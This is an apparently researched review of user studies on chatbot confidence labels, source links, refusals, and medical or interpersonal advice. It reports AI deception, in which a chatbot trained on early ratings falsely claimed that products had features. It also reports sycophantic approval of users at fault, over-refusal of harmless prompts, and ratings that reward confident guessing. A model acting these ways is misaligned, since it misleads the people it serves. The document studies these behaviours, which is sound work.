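|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| False answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

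A false answer with a high-confidence cue would look as accurate as a correct one with a low-confidence cue. If a developer could put the high cue on every correct answer and the low cue on every false one, discernment would double to 0.31. It would be 0.23 if the cues were right three times out of four, and about zero if they were always wrong.

Warren and colleagues conclude that indicators may have limited impact in practice, partly because people who saw them often gave ratings no different from those of people who saw the answer alone. This fairly describes people's average impressions. But the indicators appeared at random, so they couldn't help anyone tell correct answers from false ones, and the experiment doesn't show how much accurate indicators would help.

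Trust in the chatbot varied slightly by display. It was highest when people saw a confidence label or source icons and lowest when they saw a percentage, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Perhaps "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence". Higher trust was not a better result, since many of the answers were false.

People gave the highest ratings for having enough information to evaluate the answer when they saw source icons with a sentence of confidence or doubt (3.50, against 3.34 for the speech bubble). They felt better informed even though they were looking at screenshots and could not open the sources.

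People rated the medical answers as less accurate (3.60) than those on gardening (3.73) and physics (3.75). Warren and colleagues suggest that people weigh cues against the risk, and may follow their intuition when the stakes are high. But each topic had only one question, so the effect of risk is hard to separate from that of familiarity. Few people know the dose of labetalol. Both versions of the medical answer also advised consulting a professional, which may have raised doubts.

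### After people learned the truth

On the next screen, the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. Among those who had seen a confidence cue, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points if it was false. The type of display no longer made a significant difference. The gap in trust between correct and false answers grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to almost two standard deviations.

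Confident errors reduce trust the most. Across correct and false answers combined, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence cue and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues think a confident error is especially damaging because it violates the expectation the cue created. An interviewee who imagined such an error said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." The researchers also point to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to lose trust in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake.

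Another, simpler explanation is that high-confidence cues had raised trust beforehand, so trust could fall further. Someone whose trust falls from 4 to 2 loses more than someone whose trust falls from 3 to 2, even though both end up equally distrustful. Disappointment and a higher starting point may both have contributed.

The researchers suggest that cautious cues may be safer, since people are likely to mind following bad advice more than missing good advice. Marking almost every answer as low confidence would avoid confident errors, but users would no longer know which answers to check first.

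Each participant saw only one screenshot, so the experiment can't show how people learn from a cue. Someone who reads a hundred answers marked 85% can learn to use the mark if they find 15 wrong, or to ignore it if they find 40 wrong. The participants also had no decision to make and faced no consequences, which may have made the cues seem less important.

In ordinary use there is rarely a reveal, so people act on their first impression, and that was when the cues mattered.

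### Doubt expressed in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, some of which began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…". People who saw these first-person phrases were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no expressions of doubt. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

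As in the later experiment with labels, the researchers added doubt at random to correct and false answers. The doubt still improved people's results, apparently because they accepted fewer false answers. One possible reason is that these participants had links to open, so general doubt could lead them to evidence, whereas a screenshot has no links to open.

Such phrases help only if models use them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on false answers.

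Confidence wording that works in English may not work in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual people answered hard geography questions in English and in another language. To estimate the risk of relying on a false answer, the researchers multiplied how often people relied on confident phrases by how often models were overconfident. The estimated risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure.

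People also differ in whether they find doubt reassuring. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a master's thesis at Aalborg University in which 24 people questioned a chatbot that varied its wording. Participants generally found confident answers more credible, but one said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately", and others thought expressions of doubt were honest. Many also looked at Google's top search result and often trusted it more than the chatbot, even when the two agreed.

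### What the model's own confidence could add

Labelling answers as doubtful helps people tell true from false only if the labels appear mostly on false answers. Developers can base the labels on the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with the judgements of 301 people who saw only the text.

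The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and their confidence ranged from low to high across the questions. To test how well people and models could separate right answers from wrong ones, the researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities contained useful information that readers couldn't get from the text.

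Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them judge the answers more accurately. In a second experiment, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is B", a difference too small to matter.

In the same experiment, participants saw answers worded with low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's probability. Steyvers and colleagues later kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the closest test of the accurate cues missing from the experiment with labels, but it only selects from existing ratings, and no participant used a system that matched its wording to its probability.

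Although participants judged the answers better when the wording matched, they did not get more multiple-choice questions right. They usually kept the model's answer. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right on 39% of those questions. As in the polite-chatbot experiment, participants could doubt an answer without knowing the correct one.

The models in this study are old. Today's models are more accurate, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that they are still overconfident on average. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, about 85% of the answers marked 85% are correct. The models overstated their accuracy most on hard tasks and understated it on the easiest ones. A displayed score would therefore be too high on hard questions, where users most need a warning.

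### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is wrong. One person interviewed about confidence scores suggested bolding the parts that needed checking, and IBM researchers had already tested similar designs.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 people in total. In the first, 104 IBM employees saw an answer about the films Beyoncé had appeared in, beside a source text that they were to treat as accurate. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. They showed it with several kinds of marking, such as colors from red to green on every phrase, colors on the doubtful parts only, or numerical scores.

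People most liked the version with every phrase colored, and found it easier to check than plain text. They also trusted the system more, even though half the answer was still wrong. This may be reasonable, because a system that marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't, and people were asked about the system as a whole. An earlier report on this work, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), adds that people who had first rated the answer as accurate rightly lowered their trust once the colors revealed its errors.

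But the researchers had assigned the colors by hand, so the marking was reliable. Real systems must estimate which passages are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested such estimates with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Four of the model's answers were correct and four were false. A quarter of the people saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words.

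| | No uncertainty shown | Single score | Score per step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Only the shading significantly changed how often people agreed with the model, and it made them agree more. No display significantly changed how often they were right. With the diagram, people opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside help. If so, they judged it no better than the people who had used outside help. The displays differed in layout as well as detail, so the diagram's layout may have put people off checking.

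Part of the problem with shaded words is that the shading shows how probable the model found each word, not whether the word is right. A model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" may give each a low probability, although both are right. Kim, Liao and colleagues had already warned that such probabilities may not match what users mean by uncertainty.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume unshaded text has been checked when it hasn't. Shading based on comparing a model's repeated answers will also miss falsehoods that the model repeats every time.

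Highlights can mislead even when they don't mark uncertainty. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading problems in which colored highlights linked the answer to facts in the question. The highlights helped them recognize correct answers but made wrong ones more believable. A wrong answer can use the right facts but draw a false conclusion.

A system can also leave doubtful material out. *Hide or Highlight*, by Do and Geyer, compared four ways of showing or hiding it. According to *LLM Explainability*, a page on Do's website, removing doubtful content or replacing it with vaguer statements can raise trust while people still find the answer good. If the system identifies doubtful content accurately, the higher trust is deserved. If it removes a true and important statement, such as a warning about a side effect, readers are less likely to notice the mistake than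 if it had wrongly highlighted the statement.

### Whether people open the sources

Unlike most of these aids, links give people evidence that doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, and varied whether the answers included supporting details and clickable sources. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and false answers. Sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on false ones. People also relied less on false answers whose supporting details contradicted each other, which suggests that at least some were reading closely.

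In ordinary searches, people hardly ever open the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed figures from the browsing records of 900 US adults mentioned earlier. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI summary led to a click on a cited source. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% of visits) than when there wasn't (16%).

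Summaries appeared more often for long searches and for questions, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The records can't show that the summaries caused the differences, and they include only the first three sources in each summary. Many searches are also too trivial to be worth checking. Even so, a rate of 1% makes regular checking unlikely.

People who have to evaluate an answer open more sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students showed the most interest in ChatGPT's references, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. If the click rate is a share of all references, they opened about one per answer, since ChatGPT gave 9.5 on average. Satisfaction was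 mostly above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots whose references were poor.

In the medical experiment with uncertainty displays, people who saw no uncertainty information opened links on more than half of the questions, compared with the 1% in Google searches. They knew their task was to find the right answer, the questions were hard, and the links were in front of them. The difference suggests that people can use sources when they have a reason to, but that everyday questions seldom give them one.

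*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they give the answer little support. Readers who don't open the links may therefore trust a wrong answer that the sources could have helped them identify.

The excerpts that interviewees wanted could make answers easier to check. Warren and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which people engaged more with evidence when they could expand it within the page. The excerpts would have to be copied directly from the source, because a chatbot that misreads a page can also misquote it.

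## Experiments on refusals compared with wrong answers

How well refusals work as a safeguard depends partly on whether people would rather have no answer than a false one.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds should be considered separately because they protect different people. A chatbot that doesn't know an obscure person's birthday would probably give a false date if it answered, so refusing protects the person who asked. A chatbot asked how to break into a house might explain it correctly, and refusing protects the homeowner, whom researchers won't ask to rate the reply.

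### A false answer or none

Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 participants in the US in February 2026. They chose 36 general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum and whether you should wash chicken before cooking it. As in the standard design, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to each question. The answers appeared on screen as if a chatbot were typing them.

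Each participant read 18 replies. One group read nine correct and nine false answers. Two groups read two refusals, eight correct answers and eight false ones, and another two read four refusals, seven correct answers and seven false ones. In each pair of groups, one saw refusals without a reason, such as "I'm unable to answer that question", and the other saw refusals that also gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

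Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5.

| | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two refusals with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four refusals with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

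In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 and that of false ones at about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements, since people preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated false answers less accurate than correct ones.

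Participants gave the false answers an average accuracy rating of 3.1, near the middle of the scale, so many probably believed the answers or were unsure about them. The result therefore doesn't mean that people prefer answers they know to be false. A stricter test would compare refusals only with false answers that the same person had rated 1 or 2 for accuracy.

The choice of questions may also have lowered the ratings for refusals. The researchers left out obscure topics, and a chatbot looks incompetent when it can't say what happens if you swallow gum. People might be more forgiving of a refusal when the question is plainly hard. The satisfaction question asked about "the AI's answer", which may have lowered the ratings a little further because a refusal doesn't contain one.

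Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. For frequent refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The difference between these two effects was itself significant. People may accept a reason once or twice and then start to see it as an excuse. Even with reasons, people who received two refusals were slightly less satisfied on average across all 18 replies than people who received none (3.21 against 3.38), a difference that only just reached significance.

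People disliked the refusals but did not clearly rate the system lower because of them. At the end, they rated it on 12 qualities, such as "competent" and "trustworthy", and said whether they intended to use it again. These overall judgments did not differ significantly among the five groups. Participants were also evenly divided over the statement "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all", with an average response of 3.03 out of 5.

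Interviews show a similar split. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes how people responded to a research assistant for policy and development work that says when it doesn't know. One interviewee called "I don't know" "half of the answer to what I am looking for", which makes sense for a researcher who needs to know whether evidence exists. Another warned that after too many such replies, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Switching to a better source is better for the user than believing a false answer, even though the developer may count that person as a lost user.

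### Whether refusals make other answers more believable

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a system's answers more when it refuses some questions. They would have reason to, since a system that withholds its weakest answers should be right more often when it does answer. But people rated the accuracy of correct answers about the same whether the system refused never, rarely or often, and the same was true of false answers. They also thought the system equally confident in its answers at each refusal rate.

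The researchers suggest that users don't automatically see caution as a sign of good judgement. But they had rotated the refusals across the questions without regard to which ones a model would get wrong, so half of the answers were false in every group. Participants who gave the remaining answers no extra credit were therefore right. Like the study in which Warren and colleagues assigned confidence labels at random, this experiment can't show how people would respond to a system that refused when it was likely to be wrong.

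Suppose a chatbot would get 12 of 100 answers wrong. If it refuses 10 questions and 6 of those refusals prevent an error, it gets 6 of the remaining 90 wrong, or about 7%. A user might need to see hundreds of answers, and find out which were wrong, to notice the improvement. It may be easier to tell people why the system sometimes refuses to answer.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or withheld it on randomly chosen decisions. The quality of the advice was the same in both groups. When the adviser sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they did receive, while people who did not consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

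The researchers attribute this to mental effort. People with firm views have to reconcile each recommendation with their own judgement, so fewer recommendations mean less effort. People without such views have to decide alone when the adviser is silent. The self-described experts became less willing to accept advice over the series, but this decline was smaller when the adviser was occasionally silent.

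All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was good. If some of it had been false, the experts could also have accepted more errors. The experiment shows that withholding advice can increase reliance among some users, but not that it makes their trust better calibrated.

### The need for cognitive closure

People differ in their need for cognitive closure, which is psychologists' term for a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues measured this need before participants saw any replies, by asking them to rate six statements from 1 ("Doesn't describe me at all") to 5 ("Describes me very well"). The statements included "I don't like situations that are uncertain" and "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved." Each person's score was the average of their six ratings, and the mean score across participants was 3.19.

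The researchers expected people with a high need for closure to find refusals especially unsatisfying compared with answers, but the gap in satisfaction between the two was about 1.9 points at every level of need.

However, people with a high need for closure were somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Discernment was 0.93 for people one standard deviation below the average need and 0.72 for people one standard deviation above it. Both groups still rated correct answers as clearly more accurate than false ones.

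Need for closure also affected how people rated the whole system. People with a high need gave the system that never refused 3.64, compared with an average of about 3.23 for the four versions that refused. People with a low need rated the system that never refused lower than the others (3.06 against 3.30), but the difference was not significant. Both groups gave the refusing systems similar ratings, so they differed mainly in how they rated the system that always answered, which people with a high need for closure rated higher.

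Removing refusals to please these users would expose them to more false answers, which they are slightly less able to recognize. The researchers suggest giving them fuller explanations and clearer next steps instead. This suggestion has some support, since explanations were associated with less negative opinions of refusals among people with an average or high need for closure. But the researchers could only measure the need for closure, not assign it, so a related trait may account for these patterns.

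### How satisfaction ratings could reward guessing

The ratings in this experiment would teach a model to guess. In the group that saw two refusals with reasons, a correct answer earned 3.77 points, a false one 2.99 and a refusal 1.91. If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, then

average reward for guessing = 2.99 + 0.78*p*.

This is more than 1.91 even when *p* is zero, so a model trained on these ratings would score higher by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong than by refusing. The accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize are less extreme, since wrong answers and refusals both score zero. Ranking models by satisfaction would create the same problem, because a model could rank higher by refusing less often.

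A developer could correct for this by subtracting points for false answers. With a two-point penalty, guessing would earn 0.99 + 2.78*p*, which is more than 1.91 only if the guess has at least about a one in three chance of being right. But the developer would first need to identify the false answers, which raters often miss.

User ratings need not be the only reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a program that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The paper still recommends combining the score with separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because the score alone would mainly reward a positive tone.

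### Ratings given before an error has a cost

Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues rated each answer without having to act on it, and learned only at the end that some were false. Someone who had acted on a false answer and been harmed might well have preferred a refusal. When Warren and colleagues told people that an answer was false, their trust in the chatbot fell sharply.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a model learns from ratings given too early. They simulated customers who asked a shopping chatbot for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on the price. Under this scoring, a wrong answer that leads to an unsuitable purchase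 is worse than an answer that leads to no purchase.

When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but customers' actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When customers instead gave ratings after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and benefit both rose, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

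A language model played both the customers and the raters, so these results mainly show how early ratings affect a chatbot. The researchers also ran a study with human participants, who gained more from the chatbot trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it. The approach is harder to use for ordinary questions, because many people never discover that an answer was false, and the accuracy of a simulated outcome depends on the model that produces it.

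A penalty for errors also changes how people use AI answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could say they didn't know the answer, but access to the advice nearly stopped them from doing so, whether they asked for it or it simply appeared. Those with access were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident.

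When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalized wrong ones, participants sought and followed the AI's advice less and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. This supports the view that people value false answers less when they are penalized for errors. It also suggests that people who would otherwise recognize the limits of their knowledge may stop doing so when a fluent answer is available, a harm that satisfaction ratings don't measure.

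### Preference votes on safety refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to their prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a program to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons, separating ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a lack of information or ability. The program's labels matched his own 88% of the time.

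| | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Technical refusals won against an ordinary answer 13% of the time, and ethical refusals 4%. Pasch suggests that people see a technical refusal as a limit of the machine and an ethical one as a judgement on them.

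Many of the ethical refusals may also have been unnecessary. A moderation program found nothing unsafe in 70% of the prompts that led to them, including jokes and requests for help cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of the time for these prompts and 11% for prompts that the program flagged. They did best when the request involved illegal activity or hate (15% to 17%), though only 41 prompts were in the hate category.

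Chatbot Arena's side-by-side format puts refusals at a disadvantage, because voters can often see the answer they would otherwise have missed. Its users may also differ from ordinary users, and many probably come to test what models will do. When a request is dangerous, the voter is the person who wanted the dangerous answer, so the vote measures the downside of refusing for that person but can't show whether the model should have complied.

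Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to study whether people carry on after a refusal. A model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer an almost identical one on another. For prompts with at least a slight sign of risk, he compared how often users sent another message after a refusal with how often they did so after an answer. He could measure the effect precisely for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. In the other six he found no clear effect.

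Users who continue a conversation are not necessarily satisfied. In one dataset, Kireyev found that GPT-3.5-turbo users continued conversations more often after refusals, though the estimate was very uncertain. He attributes this to persistent users who repeated their requests. A safeguard that leads people to rephrase a dangerous question until they get an answer would score well on this measure.

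### The style of a refusal and the user's intention

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared different ways of refusing in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, with one study on technical limits and another on policy restrictions. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles and added a fourth. They asked 480 people in the US to play a role and rate a chatbot's replies to eight questions that sounded harmless. Half of the roles had a good purpose and half a bad one. For example, the person asking how to light a fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence.

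For half of the participants, the chatbot fully answered the questions with a good purpose and refused those with a bad one. For the other half it did the reverse. It refused in four ways:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with an explanation
- redirection, which declines the request but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information on the topic without useful details and without saying that it is holding anything back

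The researchers' figures imply roughly these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The style of the reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the reply, while the user's purpose accounted for less than 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into wording refusals well than into detecting bad intentions.

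People's purpose had small effects that almost cancel out in the average. People with a bad purpose were about 0.3 points less satisfied with full answers than people with a good one, but about 0.7 points more satisfied with flat refusals and 0.6 points more satisfied with explained refusals, perhaps because they could see why the chatbot had refused. Even so, switching from a flat refusal to partial compliance raised satisfaction by 2 points.

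These differences come from adding up the coefficients that Zheng and colleagues published. They contradict the paper's statement that people with a bad purpose reacted more negatively to refusals. The researchers tried to estimate separate effects for the style, the purpose and whether the chatbot refused the right people, but the first two together determine the third, so no analysis can separate all three. This problem doesn't affect the average for each combination of style and purpose.

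Participants only pretended to have bad intentions, and the researchers had checked that even the full answers contained nothing harmful. The experiment therefore tested how people feel about the different response styles, but not whether partial compliance would keep dangerous details from someone determined to get them.

People can also be satisfied with partial compliance without realizing that the reply leaves something out. By definition, the reply doesn't disclose the omission, yet people rated it at least as transparent as a refusal that came with an explanation. A camper who gets vague advice about lighting a fire may conclude that the chatbot has no better answer, or try the advice and fail, whereas after a refusal he would at least have looked elsewhere. Rewriting a harmful answer instead of refusing can likewise leave users unaware that something is missing.

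Redirection is more open about declining than partial compliance is, and people were much less satisfied with it. It also gave them less information on what they had asked about, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in satisfaction was due to the openness. Testing a reply with the same general information as partial compliance, plus a sentence saying that it leaves out the details, would help to separate the two effects.

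## Studies of whether people recognise harmful answers

Experiments on refusals rarely show participants the harmful answer that a refusal would have prevented. In other studies, researchers have shown people bad advice or asked them about harm they had already suffered. Participants noticed insults but often trusted inaccurate or flattering advice.

### Why harm is harder to score than falsehood

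Researchers can look up whether a date or a dose is correct, but they often have no reference for whether an answer is harmful. The advice "Stop speaking to your brother" may protect someone whose brother is violent but isolate someone who has had a minor quarrel. Raters who see only the reply have to guess the asker's situation, so they can reasonably disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

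Raters may also agree on what a reply says but disagree on how bad it is. A joke about fat people may seem merely rude to one rater, while another remembers similar jokes from years of bullying. A researcher can mark a rater wrong for saying that Marie Curie was born in Marseille, but to mark either rating of the joke wrong, the researcher would need a reason to prefer one rater's experience to the other's.

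Unlike falsehood, harm also depends on how people use an answer. Bad advice may hurt nobody until someone follows it, and the person it hurts may not be the one who asked. Few researchers can wait to see whether harm occurs, so most ask experts to rate the advice or ask people what they would do with it.

### Medical answers of low accuracy

Medicine comes closest to having a standard for judging answers, because doctors can check the advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions posted on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated whether each AI answer was accurate as "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

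In the main experiment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions with answers, without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written each answer. They imagined being the patient and rated most qualities of the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
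| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers nearly as much as the high-accuracy ones and were about as willing to follow them. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Another 98 people tried to tell whether a doctor or AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

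A question about whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin shows why readers find it hard to recognise harmful answers. The model's answer was that it might, but that this was not guaranteed. The doctor said no, because the usual treatment is a tube that drains the air. A reader without medical training can't tell which answer is right, and the model's sounds suitably cautious.

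The results are weaker evidence about dangerous advice than they appear, because the physicians rated accuracy, not danger. An answer counted as low accuracy even if three of them said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Shekar and colleagues describe the low-accuracy answers as potentially harmful, but don't report how many could have hurt someone.

The physicians' ratings may also have been too harsh. When physicians knew which answers came from AI, they rated those answers much less accurate than the doctors' answers. Other physicians, who rated the same answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference. The original four apparently knew they were judging AI, so some of the answers they marked down may have been better than their ratings suggest. If so, participants who trusted those answers were less mistaken than they seem.

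The doctors' replies from HealthTap also set a low standard for comparison. They averaged 47 words and some contained typing errors, so people who trusted the model as much as these replies might not trust it as much as their own doctor. GPT-3 is an old model, though people may find newer models' bad answers no easier to spot.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Physicians cannot check advice about personal conflicts the way they check medical advice. The usual worry about such advice is sycophancy, which here means approving of what users have done whether or not they deserve it. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked if it had been all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no cans. The person who wrote the most popular human reply explained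 that visitors were supposed to take their trash home.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may be less flattering.

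Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested the effects of such approval. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model's instructions, quoted in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), were to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

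Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows how ratings after approval differed from ratings after disapproval.

| | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
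| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflicts. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to real behavior than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

People rated the quality of the approving replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted their source more and were more inclined to ask it for advice again. Few seem to have noticed the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the approving and disapproving models as "objective" or "fair" about equally often.

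In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. The AI group trusted the reply less and thought it was worse, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. Someone who says they don't trust chatbots may therefore still become surer after using one that the other person was at fault.

The experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much either one affects people compared with a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The disapproving replies may therefore account for as much of the measured effect as the approving ones.

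It is also unclear how much of the effect in the third experiment was harmful, because the researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who had been at fault. An approving model might stop someone from making an apology they owed, and a disapproving one might persuade someone to apologize for something they hadn't done. Harm is easier to argue for in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had judged the person to be wrong. Still, it is worrying that people in the third experiment adopted a verdict the researchers had fixed before hearing about the conflict, whether that verdict was approving or disapproving.

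### How people can like an answer that harms them

As with the shopping chatbot described earlier, people rate flattering advice before they know how it will harm them. Someone who has just quarrelled with a friend sees a clear, sympathetic reply that supports their view. The friend, who is also harmed, does not rate the reply.

The reply may also leave out information that would reveal the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A reader who isn't reminded that the friend had waited an hour in the rain has less reason to question the verdict. Flattery also agrees with what the reader already thinks, so it is less likely than a false answer to clash with something they know. Consistent with this explanation, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs up than usual to real conversations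 that risked distorting people's judgement.

Good advice can also get low ratings. A student who failed an exam may find it unhelpful to hear that he should have gone to the lectures, even if he needs to hear it. A low rating may mean that an answer insulted the user or that it told them something true but unwelcome. Ratings of how much users like an answer therefore can't stand in for ratings of harm, and a researcher studying harm has to ask someone other than the user or ask the user again later.

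### Practitioners watch a chatbot respond to a suicidal client

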